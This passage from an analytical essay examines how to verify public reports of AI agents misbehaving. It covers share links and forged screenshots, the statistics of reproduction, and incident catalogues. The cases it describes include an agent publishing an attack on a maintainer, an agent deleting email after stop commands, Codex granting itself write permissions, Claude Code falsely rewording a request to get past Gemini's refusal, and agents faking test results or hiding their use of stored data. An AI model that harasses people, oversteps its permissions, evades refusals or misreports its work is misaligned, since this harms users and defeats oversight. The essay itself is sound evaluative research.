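4. Look for independent copies. Reposts of one screenshot don't count, even if there are thousands of them. If a second person captured the same behavior in their own session, the report no longer depends on one person's honesty.

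5. Ask the poster for the full context, including earlier messages, attached files, custom instructions and memory settings. A screen recording in which the poster reloads the page and scrolls through the whole chat is better than another screenshot, because reloading normally erases text changed with developer tools. A refusal isn't evidence of fraud, since the rest of the chat may be private.

6. Try to reproduce the behavior. Success shows that the model can behave this way, which makes the report more believable, but it doesn't prove that this particular conversation took place.

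7. Ask the developer, which may have its own record of the session. A company has little reason to confirm an embarrassing incident that never happened, so a confirmation is strong evidence. A denial is weaker because it also serves the company's interests.

### What does a share link prove?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked" and are therefore highly reliable evidence. They are right that a link is much harder to forge than a screenshot. The page comes from the chatbot company's own server, so editing the text in a browser changes nothing for anyone else who opens the link. But the companies' own documentation shows that a link can leave out material that a checker would need:

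| Service | What a public link shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A conversation, or a single response, as of the last time the user created or updated the link | The rest of the chat, if the user shared one response; the list of memories and other personal sources behind a reply |
| Claude | All messages up to the moment of sharing, and documents or apps that Claude made in the chat | Attached files; raw data from connected tools |
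| Gemini | One prompt and its response, or the whole chat | The rest of the chat, if the user shared one exchange; the instructions of a customized version, called a Gem |

OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes an option to share a single response, which makes deception very easy. A user can ask for a sentence about escaping to another server, then post a genuine link that shows only the reply. A user who shares the full conversation can still hide the request in custom instructions. The list of sources under a response might reveal this to the user, but shared links omit the list.

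Claude's links have a different gap. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* explains that a snapshot hides the raw data Claude retrieved through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Suppose Claude looks up sales figures in a company database, and a user complains that it made up the figures it gave. The link would show those figures but not the data Claude received, so a reader couldn't tell whether Claude made up the figures or the database was wrong.

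According to Google's help page on sharing Gemini chats, a link to a chat with a Gem always includes the Gem's name, but the user chooses whether to include its instructions. If the user leaves them out, readers would know that the Gem had custom instructions but not what they were.

Criminals have used genuine links to shared chats to mislead people. In *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), the security company Kaspersky described a fake installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attackers prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then hid the earlier dialogue so readers couldn't see why ChatGPT had written it. They bought search ads that led to the shared chat on the official ChatGPT site, and readers who followed the guide installed software that stole their passwords.

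A page at an official address may not even be a conversation. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a page on the real ChatGPT site that looked like a notice about high traffic and told visitors to download an app. An attacker had made it with ChatGPT's feature for displaying code as a web page, as a "Show code" button at the top revealed. The same feature could presumably display an invented conversation. A checker should therefore look at the full address as well as the domain. According to OpenAI's documentation, links to shared conversations contain "/share/", whereas this page's address contained "/s/".

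Share links are also unavailable for many of the incidents that matter most. Business customers of ChatGPT and Claude can't create links that the public can open, and an agent working in a programmer's command window may have no sharing page. Links that do exist may not last, so a checker should save a copy on the first day. A ChatGPT link stops working if its creator deletes the conversation, and Gemini links expire after six months by default.

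A share link is good evidence that the service stored the words on the page, but a checker still needs the poster's help or the developer's records to rule out hidden instructions.

### Why a failed reproduction proves little

A model's answers vary, so the same request can produce many harmless answers before a bad one. If a behavior has probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance that it never appears in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$.

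If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs, someone who tries to reproduce it 100 times has a $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$ chance of never seeing it, even though the report is true. They would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

We can also calculate how much a failure should change our minds. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a screenshot is fake, and that if it is real, the behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs. After 100 failed attempts, the probability that it is real falls only to

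$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.905}{0.5 \times 0.905 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.475$$

If the poster had instead claimed that the behavior happens half the time, ten failures in a row would reduce the probability from 50% to about 0.1%. Failed reproductions are therefore strong evidence against a supposedly common behavior but almost no evidence against a rare one. Most alarming screenshots probably show rare behavior. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce 100 of them daily, and hardly anyone who tries to reproduce one will succeed.

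The calculation also assumes that the checker is testing the same model under the same conditions. The developer may have changed the model since the original post, and the checker may not have the user's memory settings or the 50 messages that came before the screenshot. Failure to reproduce the response under different conditions is even weaker evidence that the screenshot is fake.

### Two historical cases

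In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for everyone in the United States. Users soon posted screenshots of absurd answers, such as advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. In its first statement, quoted by Digital Trends, Google mentioned examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Grouping the two is unhelpful because a genuine but rare answer would also be hard to reproduce.

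In a later blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google said that screenshots of answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression were fake and that those answers had never appeared. It also admitted that some strange answers were real, including the ones about rocks and glue.

The rock answer passes several of the checks. In *Google's AI search setback*, a Platformer reporter independently confirmed that the search engine was recommending eating one to three rocks a day. Google also admitted, against its own interest, that the answer came from a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and explained that few other pages discussed the question.

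The blog post gives no evidence that the answers Google called fake were fake. Google is probably right, since it could presumably check its own records and it admitted other embarrassing mistakes in the same post. It advised readers who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. But by then it had made more than a dozen technical changes to prevent bad answers, so the search might no longer reproduce a genuine error. The search would have been a much more useful test on the day a screenshot first appeared.

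Nobody seems to have counted the fakes. Google wrote of "a very large number", Platformer reported that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, and SHOOTonline reported that a few fakes spread widely. These accounts show that people forge AI screenshots when a company's mistakes are in the news, but they don't give a rate that could be applied to the posts in the CLTR study.

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was asking Gemini for help with homework about aging adults when it replied with a paragraph of abuse that ended "Please die. Please." The message was so extreme that many readers could reasonably have thought a screenshot of it was fake.

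The user who posted screenshots of Gemini's threat also posted a link to the conversation, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*. Readers could see that Gemini had answered around 20 questions normally before the threat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* also includes the link, so later researchers could check the conversation, at least until the link expired.

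Google then confirmed the reply. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the company called it one of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give and said it violated Google's policies. In another statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said it appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". If so, other people's failure to get the same reply from a new chat would have been almost no evidence that the screenshot was fake.

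The link and Google's confirmation leave little doubt that Gemini produced the message, but they don't fully explain why. Some users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot with hidden instructions. Reddy denied this, and CBS News reported that Google had not answered specific questions about whether such manipulation was possible. Google's description of the reply as nonsensical makes manipulation less likely but does not rule it out.

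### The screenshot that CLTR could not verify

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a report could mislead them: a forged transcript, an exaggerated claim, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, or an experiment that looks like real use. Their main safeguard against all four is the scoring prompt, which penalizes jokes, advertising and implausible evidence.

These instructions should remove many crude fakes, but a careful forger can make a plausible one by imitating a well-known incident. A plausibility test can also penalize a genuine report of something new. The researchers looked into the background of only some incidents, and they suggest contacting the posters when a use of the data requires more certainty.

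In the most intriguing unverified screenshot, the model that summarizes Claude's hidden reasoning apparently refuses to summarize it. The stated objection is that the original reasoning contains hidden text in hex encoding, which represents letters as numbers, and in Unicode tag characters, which are invisible on most screens. Although the screenshot is unverified, the study's caption calls this "an example of inter-model scheming".

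There are at least three explanations for the screenshot. Someone may have forged it. Claude may have disguised its reasoning to deceive the summarizer, as the caption suggests. Or the user may have put encoded text in the prompt, and Claude may have copied it into its reasoning while trying to decode it. The summarizer's refusal gives some support to this last explanation. It includes the words "I understand what you're testing" and mentions "hidden messages embedded in prompts", so the summarizer seems to have treated its input as a person's test.

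The study lists post numbers for its main examples but prints this picture without one, so a reader can't easily find the first poster. The picture shows only the reasoning panel, without the user's prompt, the model's name or a date to compare with the interface. A share link might reveal the prompt, although it's unclear from Anthropic's help page whether shared chats include the reasoning summary. Similar refusals posted by other users from their own sessions would make forgery much less likely but wouldn't show what caused them.

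Asking the poster what they typed immediately before the panel appeared would be most useful. A researcher could also send Claude a few hundred ordinary prompts that contain hex and invisible characters. If the summarizer often responded with a similar refusal, that could explain the panel without supposing that Claude was deceiving anyone. If it never did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the original event might be rare or the summarizer might have changed. Only Anthropic could compare the summary with the original reasoning, if it still had the record.

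On the published evidence, the screenshot does not show that one model tried to deceive another, and the caption claims too much.

### Could technology settle the question?

Yang and colleagues recommend wider use of watermarks, which are hidden patterns that an image generator adds to its output. They report that recent watermarks increasingly survive cropping, compression and resizing. A watermark can show that a cooperating company's software generated a supposed screenshot. A missing watermark doesn't show that the screenshot is real, because a forger can use a generator without watermarks or edit the page text in a browser.

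Content credentials, based on an open standard called C2PA, are signed records that software attaches to a file to describe how someone created and edited it. Some cameras and image generators already add them. The record can disappear when a website processes an upload or when someone takes a screenshot of the image. Even if a phone signed every screenshot, the signature would only certify what was on the screen, including any text the user had just changed.

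A signature from the AI company would be more useful. The company would use a secret key to calculate a code from the prompt, response, model name and time. Anyone could check the code with a matching public key, and changing a single letter would make the check fail. The signature would also need to cover custom instructions, memories and attached files, or it would have the same gaps as a share link. The company could sign each part separately so that users could hide private material while showing that they had hidden something. The sharing pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe signed transcripts like this.

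TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, tries to provide proof without the company's cooperation. Websites normally encrypt their traffic with keys that the user's browser also holds, so the user could fabricate a record of the session afterward. With TLSNotary, the browser and an independent verifier each hold part of the key during the session, which prevents the user from altering the record alone. The user can later reveal selected parts and prove that they came from the website.

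This would defeat the browser-editing trick, as long as the verifier is honest and doesn't collude with the user. Users could do it after an incident by reopening the saved chat and having the verifier take part while the page loads. But they could still reveal only the alarming reply and withhold the request that produced it. The method is also less suited to an agent's log on a user's own computer, since there may be no saved page to load from a server. For those incidents, a checker still depends mostly on the complete log, the poster's cooperation and any traces the agent left on systems the poster doesn't control.

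## Did the AI do it, and was it more than an error?

Even an authentic transcript can leave open whether an AI system or a person produced the behavior, and whether someone told the system to do it. If nobody did, the system may have been pursuing a goal its user didn't want, or it may have forgotten an instruction, misunderstood one or run into a software fault. Some of the best-known incidents of early 2026 look different once these possibilities are separated.

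### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The matplotlib case was the only incident that scored 8 in the CLTR study. It began in February 2026, when a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then attacked him in a 1,100-word post.

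Secondhand accounts of the case need care. Ars Technica published an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later admitted it.

The best early evidence came from GitHub's public records. A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity, which ran at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, since few people could keep up that pace, but the operator could have sent the agent a message shortly before the attack, and GitHub's records would not show it. The blogger Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt it to do so while staying in full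 control.

The operator then came forward anonymously. Their statement appears in Shambaugh's later post, also available as the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They usually sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the agent's post before it was published, though one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not".

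Shambaugh weighed three scenarios:

| Scenario | His odds | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post on its own | 75% | Continuous activity; comments by the agent that corrective guidance came only afterward | Nobody has published the operator's messages |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout and left the agent running for six days | The agent apologized and attacked nobody else |
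| A person posed as an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before | Long, researched posts appeared faster than a person could write them |

The operator could post to the agent's blog, so they evidently controlled the agent, but this doesn't show that they told the truth about how they used it. To check, an investigator would need the agent's session logs, including every message from the operator. The model providers might have some of these records, but none has the whole exchange because the operator switched between several of them.

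### Did the configuration amount to an instruction?

The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and, under "Don't stand down", to push back when necessary. The instructions also included "Don't be an asshole."

Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent acted outside these instructions and its deployer's intentions, which is only partly convincing. Nothing in the file mentions attacking people, and the attack seems to break the rule against being an asshole. But the agent had been told to push back against bullies, and if it treated the rejection as bullying, it was following its instructions badly rather than abandoning them.

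It is also unclear who wrote those lines. OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. A dated history of the file would show how it changed. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless setup. If the agent wrote them, its instructions drifted without anyone deciding they should, which is much harder for an operator to prevent by writing a better file.

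The agent published the attack under its own account and linked to it in the discussion of its code. Because the agent hid nothing, the study lists this case, its highest-scoring incident, as strategic misalignment, which is related to scheming but does not meet the study's definition of it.

### Who wrote the viral posts on Moltbook?

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. People could supposedly read it but not post. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and asking for private channels that humans couldn't read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

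Some of the most alarming posts came from people. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared a post that called for spaces closed to human observers. MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). In *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) reports that a researcher investigated three viral screenshots about private communication. The researcher traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

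People could easily impersonate agents on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media found an exposed database that let people post as any agent. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing Moltbook's check that users are agents to post spam and hidden instructions aimed at other agents.

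Li tried to estimate how common human involvement was across the whole site. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular times, while a person who prompts it will interrupt the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

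$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 5.2 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard and 54.8% were human-influenced.

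These percentages may understate how many agents are autonomous, because an agent may wake on schedule but post only when it has something to post about. If it posts at random on a share $q$ of its wakings, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-q}$. An agent that posts on half of its wakings has a CoV of about 0.71, which is too high for it to count as autonomous even if no person intervenes.

A single long interruption has a bigger effect, and Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent with 40 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.24, so it would count as human-influenced. Unless Li excluded it from the calculation, the shutdown would have put many regular agents in the wrong group. The autonomous share was much higher in two shorter periods after the restart (47.9% and 39.3%), though short periods tend to make any account look more regular.

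Li checks the method mainly against the order in which accounts returned after the shutdown, because neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing groups. But Li interprets the restart in two incompatible ways. In one place Li argues that human-influenced accounts returned first because people had to log their agents in again, and in another that autonomous agents returned first because they needed no manual setup.

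Li also found that no viral theme started with a clearly autonomous account, but could classify only four of the six original posters from timing data. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$).

So the 54.8% figure is not an estimate of how many posts people wrote, because a person may have told an agent to post immediately and left every word to the model. The investigations of individual posts are better evidence of human authorship because they identified who was responsible for particular words.

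Even a post that no human prompted is weak evidence of an agent's goals. Kahn points out that language models were trained on a great deal of science fiction about robots and on many Reddit posts in which users ask to talk in private. A model on a forum for bots is likely to produce similar text, and other agents then read the post and continue the theme. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), called the result "more puppetry than autonomy", partly because people also write the agents' personality files.

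### Why did the agent keep deleting email?

An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, despite her orders to stop. She had asked it only to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, labeling one command a "Nuclear option". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

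Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary. Her instructions had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval.

That plausibly explains why the deletions began. It doesn't explain why the agent kept going, because Yue sent the stop messages after the deletions had started.

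The software may not have treated those messages as commands to stop. OpenClaw halts an agent when the user sends certain phrases. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, published by OpenClaw (2026) at about the time of Yue's post, add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list. Yue had typed both. The notes don't mention her case, but they suggest that her version handled both phrases as ordinary messages, which might have had to wait until the agent finished what it was doing.

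If the model hadn't yet received Yue's messages, the agent didn't defy her. If the model did receive them and carried on, it failed to follow a very clear order, which would be more worrying. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, but a log could if it recorded when each message entered the model's input.

Public catalogues describe the event differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list it under misalignment and write that the agent was "explicitly ignoring" the commands. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls it a malfunction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), created almost four months after the event, includes Yue's explanation about compaction. On the available evidence, "malfunction" is the safer word. The agent displayed its commands in the chat while it worked, so there is no sign that it was hiding the deletions.

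### Who was to blame for the Kiro outage?

The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which the Financial Times linked to Amazon's coding tool Kiro, is harder to assess because there is no public transcript. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

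Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", on the grounds that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent made the mistake in this case, even though a person could have made it too.

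These accounts are compatible, because the access controls can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment and Kiro's judgment can explain why it did so. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did or what the engineers asked for, so it gives no reason to rule out a bad decision by the tool. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which is a sensible remedy for bad decisions by either people or AI.

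None of this suggests scheming. Kiro was apparently trying to fix the problem it had been given, and nobody has reported that it broke an explicit prohibition or hid the deletion. If the Financial Times account is right, the incident is best described as a drastic choice by a tool with too much access.

### What would distinguish scheming from an error?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred. They found the more severe harms in their data hard to attribute to strategic scheming, because poor understanding could often explain them. They expect that explanation to become less plausible for some behaviors as models improve.

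Knowing whether the system had the relevant information helps distinguish an error from something more. In one CLTR incident, OpenAI's Codex was running in a mode that allowed it to read files but not change them. Codex acknowledged this limit in its written reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file. Forgetting is a poor explanation because Codex had mentioned the restriction shortly before breaking it. It might still have misunderstood how strict the limit was.

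Concealment is stronger evidence, but only if it involves more than a false statement. Claude Opus 4.6 twice told its user that it had saved files when it hadn't. It may have been deceiving the user, or it may have given a plausible answer without checking. If it had also created empty files with the right names, failure to check would be a much less likely explanation.

A pattern across many cases can also help. If an agent's false reports were random errors, it should sometimes report failure when it had succeeded. If nearly all its false reports claim success, the errors aren't random. The cause could be a goal of appearing successful, or just a habit from training on examples in which the assistant usually succeeds. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by varying whether the agent expects someone to check its work. A habit should persist either way, but a strategic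 agent has a reason to lie less when it expects to be caught.

An AI can also deceive to serve its user's goal. When Gemini, another company's model, refused to transcribe a YouTube video, Claude Code rewrote the request to say, falsely, that the transcript was for people with impaired hearing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count this as scheming. Whether that is right depends on whose intentions matter, but it would be false to say that Claude Code schemed against its user, who wanted the transcript.

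### Why a confession is weak evidence

Many reports end with the AI system admitting guilt after the user confronts it. One agent recommended a technical design that kept it at the center of a project, then said it had a "control bias" when the user challenged it. CofounderGPT said it had faked its results "so you'd stop being angry". Such replies sound like explanations of motive, and people often post them as proof.

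A chatbot answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It has no reliable record of the internal computation behind its earlier action. If a user is angry about a deleted folder, an apology that gives a humanlike motive is a natural continuation. Companies also train chatbots to be agreeable, so users can easily lead them to accept an accusation.

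A rough calculation shows how little a confession can add. Suppose that one in ten suspicious incidents involves a real hidden motive. When users accuse the system, it confesses to one in 90% of those cases, but also in 80% of the cases that were ordinary errors. After a confession, the probability of a hidden motive is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11$$

It has risen from 10% to about 11%. The rates are invented, but researchers could measure the second one by accusing models of motives for harmless errors that the researchers themselves had caused.

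MJ Rathbun's account of itself is also weak evidence. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it after the attack to stop wasting effort arguing with maintainers, but it also named itself as that operator. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight. His table of evidence still includes the agent's comments about when the guidance came, so that item deserves little weight too.

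Confessions are more useful when they contain facts that someone can check. One AI system admitted that it had never run the trading tests whose results it had reported. A user can check this by looking for the test files and the record of commands. The system's explanation, that it wanted "to sound authoritative", can't be checked this way.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because nobody has accused the model of anything yet. But this reasoning can be unfaithful, so a line such as "I should conceal this from the user" may not indicate real scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore advise extra caution with incidents where the evidence is mainly the model's reasoning.

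The evidence is stronger when reasoning and behavior match. In one case, Gemini mentioned a user's past experience with a software tool. When the user asked how it knew, its reasoning contained a plan to hide that it had used stored personal information. It then told the user that it had inferred this. A reader can confirm that the answer was false by comparing it with the stored information, without having to interpret the reasoning.

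### Is this the chimpanzee mistake again?

In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes sign language and reported impressive exchanges. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised the chimpanzee Nim for one such project, later studied the recordings and found that Nim was largely imitating or responding to his teachers' signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* draws on this history to object to anecdotes and humanlike descriptions in research on AI scheming, and also argues that this research lacks a clear theory of what it is testing.

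The comparison applies well to public evidence, because an accusing user can prompt a confession much as a teacher's signs prompted Nim. On Moltbook, people wrote some of the posts attributed to agents. Reports can also be worded in a way that assumes an answer. "The agent ignored her commands" implies that it received them, whereas "The agent kept deleting after three stop messages" describes what Yue's screenshot shows without assuming why.

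The usual reply is that behavior matters whatever its cause. Yue's emails were gone whether the agent had defied her or forgotten her instructions. Kahn, who is skeptical of the Moltbook stories, accepts that for agents with real tools, the difference between imitating a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot". Shambaugh thinks his own case is bad news either way. If an operator ordered the attack, harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace, and if nobody did, an agent chose to attack a person who stood in its way.

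This reply is right about harm and gives a good reason to record incidents without first proving a motive, but prevention and prediction depend on the cause. If compaction erased Yue's instruction, the developers can store such instructions outside the summary and add a reliable stop button. If an agent wanted to empty the inbox and knew she objected, it might look for a way around the button. The cause also affects what we should expect from more capable models. Better memory should reduce forgotten instructions, but better planning could make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

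*Lessons from a Chimp* is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of the word "scheming" than as a reason to stop collecting incidents. An anecdote can't establish a motive, but it can report a real problem that someone has to deal with, such as a missing database.

### Scoring overreach and deception separately

METR's catalogue includes incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misaligned behavior. METR rates each incident separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done).

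Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. At higher levels, it defeats routine security or monitoring, and at the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks incidents within each level, using how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing for overreach, and how hard the behavior would have been to discover for deception.

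The June 2026 version of the catalogue lists 44 incidents, including two that companies shared anonymously. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

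The catalogue also can't be used to compare companies. Of the 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that publish nothing don't appear in this part of the catalogue.

Rating overreach and deception separately preserves differences that a single score would hide. The matplotlib agent would probably rate fairly high for overreach and very low for deception, since it attacked Shambaugh in public. In another CLTR incident, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. That would rate much higher for deception than for overreach. The two problems also need different remedies. Narrower permissions would limit the matplotlib agent, while Grok's user needed an independent way to check its claims.

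METR's scales don't rate the strength of the evidence, which the Observatory's 0-to-9 score at least tries to include. METR notes that companies often publish very little about an incident, which makes it harder to grade. Its definition of overreach also requires the agent to have acted knowingly, which is the point in dispute in Yue's case. A better catalogue would record overreach, deception and the quality of the evidence separately, along with whether the agent had the relevant instruction in its input when it acted. For the deleted emails, that last entry would be "unknown" until someone published the log.

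## Which platforms, languages and users are missing?

Nobody can examine the log of an incident that was never reported. Suppose a coding agent at an insurance company in São Paulo tells its user that it ran a set of tests, but it never ran them. The Observatory will count this incident only if it gets past seven obstacles:

| Where the incident can drop out | In this example | Behavior this tends to hide |
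|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | The user never opens the test results | Successful deception, small or gradual changes |
| The user doesn't think it is worth mentioning | "It does that sometimes" | Minor failures that people have got used to |
| The user doesn't post it publicly | The employer forbids it, so the complaint stays in the office chat | Failures in companies, hospitals and government |
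| The post is on another platform | The user tells a Discord group | Failures in whatever people discuss there |
| The post is in another language | "O Claude mentiu" ("Claude lied") | Failures that mainly affect people who don't write in English |
| The post has no image or share link | The user pastes the log as text | Long agent sessions that don't fit in a screenshot |
| The post lacks the search terms | "Claude never ran the tests lol" | Anything people describe in mild or unusual words |

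Nobody knows what share of incidents gets past each of the seven obstacles. If half of those that reached each one got past it, fewer than 1 in 100 would get past all seven, and the pipeline's screening and scoring could still reject those.

Public posts undercount incidents, and they also distort the mix because some kinds are much easier to notice than others. Suppose agents delete important files 1,000 times and invent test results 1,000 times. Users notice 90% of the deletions but only 5% of the invented results, and they post about 10% of the incidents they notice. That produces 90 posts about deleted files and 5 about invented results, so deletion looks 18 times as common.

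A deception that succeeds completely is never reported, so user reports overrepresent clumsy ones. In one CLTR case, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi couldn't start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and it pretended to be Opus for seven hours before confessing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the deceptions in their data were about fake activities, which users can often discover by looking for the results. If an assistant leaves an inconvenient fact out of a summary, the user has nothing to look for. The lack of subtle deception in public posts is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare.

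Users also have less reason to complain about misbehavior that helps them. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that got its user a place in a popular morning class at an Australian gym by removing another member from the waiting list. That member had good reason to complain but had no transcript and probably didn't know an AI agent was involved.

### Who posts on X?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X because many people there use AI professionally or are interested in AI safety, and because earlier incidents, such as Replit's deleted database, first came to light there. This makes X a good place to look for incidents, but its users are unlike most people who use AI. According to Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases.

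Developers can catch an AI system misbehaving more easily than most users can. They can read its commands, compare versions of a file and run the code to see whether it works. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test can't check the answer in these ways. A large number of incidents involving coding agents therefore doesn't show that those agents behave worse than chatbots used in health care or education. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to under-represent both fields.

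The scoring prompt adds another bias. It instructs the model not to treat a post as credible evidence if the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial. This removes a lot of nonsense, but it also makes the study likely to miss posts from people whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged. The most serious harm discussed in the study is of this kind. A lawsuit alleges that a chatbot validated the paranoid beliefs of a person involved in a murder-suicide. The case became public through the lawsuit and a Reuters report, and that person's own posts would probably not have counted as credible.

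### What would other platforms add?

The platforms differ in who uses them and how much an outsider can read. The sizes below are rough, and whether researchers may lawfully collect the posts is a separate question.

| Platform | Size | What outsiders can read | AI reports likely to appear there |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Hundreds of millions of users | Public posts | Short posts with screenshots, often from developers |
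| Reddit | Hundreds of millions | Most threads | Long accounts with replies, including from users of companion chatbots |
| GitHub | More than 100 million accounts | Public projects, but not private ones | Bug reports with commands and logs |
| Discord | Hundreds of millions | Little without joining a group | Requests for help with particular AI tools |
| Hacker News | Much smaller, mostly people in technology | Everything | Technical discussion, almost all in text |
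| Weibo | Hundreds of millions, mostly in China | Many posts, though some need a login | Short public complaints and viral stories |
| Xiaohongshu | Hundreds of millions, mostly in China | Limited outside the app | Screenshots of everyday and personal use |
| Zhihu | Tens of millions, mostly in China | Many answers, though some need a login | Long explanations and comparisons of models |

Adding Reddit would probably do the most to correct the bias toward developers, because people there discuss AI companions, homework and health as well as code. Adding GitHub would bring in more developers, but it would also provide better evidence, since bug reports often include the exact commands.

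The existing pipeline would need changes to work on these sites. Hacker News comments contain no images, so both the search and the scoring prompt would reject nearly all of them. The image requirement should probably change for X as well, since it also excludes complete logs that people paste as text.

### Were the search terms only in English?

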